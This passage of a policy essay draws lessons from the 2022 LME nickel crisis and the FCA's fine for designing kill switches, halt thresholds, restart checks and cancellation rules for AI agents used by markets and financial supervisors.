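The courts reviewed only whether the decision was lawful. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) examines how well the exchange had been run. On 7 March the price reached the outer band for the first time since the LME introduced it in 2018. The team in Hong Kong widened the band from $2,350 to $6,000. The next morning, traders complained that the system was rejecting their orders, and the team switched the bands off. The team had been trained to let genuine trades through, and nobody had told it how worried senior managers were. It sent routine emails about the rising price to mailboxes that nobody read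 at night.

In the next hour and twenty minutes the price rose from $60,000 to over $101,000. Only senior managers could suspend the market, but junior staff could switch off its only automatic protection without asking them. The managers did not learn until about 9 March that it had been switched off, so Chamberlain cancelled the trades without knowing this. The LME had also kept no reliable record of its changes to the bands.

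The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the LME settled early. It was the FCA's first fine of a recognised exchange. But the FCA found that the main cause of the price swings was the interaction between the exchange and large positions held outside it, which the LME could not see. The LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

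After the crisis, the LME limited daily price moves to 15% from the previous close. Under this limit, nickel could have risen to at most about $33,300 on 7 March and $38,200 on 8 March, and the exchange would probably not have had to cancel trades on the scale it did. But the companies with short positions would still have needed to buy, and might have paid higher prices outside the exchange.

### A kill switch for faulty AI?

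The Bank of England has begun to ask whether markets need similar limits for AI. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank would test for herding, in which many AI systems sell at the same time and deepen a fall. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets together with Germany's central bank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that this work could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

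CNA listed these switches among measures "under consideration" and saw signs of a shift towards special rules for AI, but the speech itself only raises the question of whether such guardrails are needed. The Bank does not appear to have published a design since.

A switch that stopped only faulty AI would be hard to build, because exchanges would have to work out within seconds which orders came from AI models and which of those models were at fault. Cutting off all AI agents would be simpler, but some of them might be the only buyers left. Halting trading for everyone avoids both problems because nobody has to diagnose the cause. It could still produce a magnet effect, perhaps a stronger one than in China, if many agents react to the approaching threshold at once. Simulations could test for this before a regulator chooses the thresholds.

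### What a supervisor could copy

A supervisor could publish some of the thresholds at which its agent stops. For example, it could announce that the agent will stop writing to banks once officials uphold five complaints about its letters in a week. Banks and auditors could then notice if the authority ignored its own limit. Only upheld complaints should count, because otherwise banks that dislike the agent's questions could stop them by complaining together. Thresholds that decide which banks look suspicious should stay secret so that banks cannot game them. Similarly, the EU standard for exchanges requires them to publish their policies on halts and cancellations but not the exact settings of their volatility controls.

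The thresholds also need to be far enough apart. If three upheld complaints stop one type of letter and a fourth stops the whole agent, officials have hardly any time in between to find the fault.

Timed pauses need more adaptation. A stock market reopens after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has found the cause, because investors suffer if they cannot trade. A bank suffers little if a routine question arrives a day late, so the agent should not restart automatically when a pause ends. A deadline can instead be used to press officials to decide. If nobody has approved a restart by the end of the next working day, the pause becomes a full suspension and staff take over the work by hand. However, alerts from a tool that warns of deposit withdrawals should return automatically unless an official decides otherwise.

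Traders can withdraw old orders before a reopening auction, and a similar check would help when a suspended AI agent is switched back on. An agent that has been off for two days may have a hundred letters waiting, some about figures that banks have since corrected. Officials should see the whole queue, delete the outdated letters and release the rest in batches.

The nickel case is the best argument for setting cancellation rules in advance. A supervisor could announce that, after a serious fault, it will withdraw every unanswered information request that the faulty version has sent since its last successful test. The date of that test would serve as the "last known good state", and setting this rule in advance would prevent a dispute over when the fault began. The notice of suspension should also warn banks that earlier requests may be withdrawn, so that they can stop work or object. Capital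 decisions need individual review because banks, unlike traders at the LME, have not agreed by contract to a general power of cancellation.

No one on duty should be able to switch off a limit on their own just because it is blocking work. The Hong Kong team saw rejected orders as an obstacle to genuine trades, and officials with a backlog could easily see an agent's blocked letters the same way. Officials should be free to tighten a limit at once, but loosening one should require a second person's consent and immediately alert whoever can suspend the agent.
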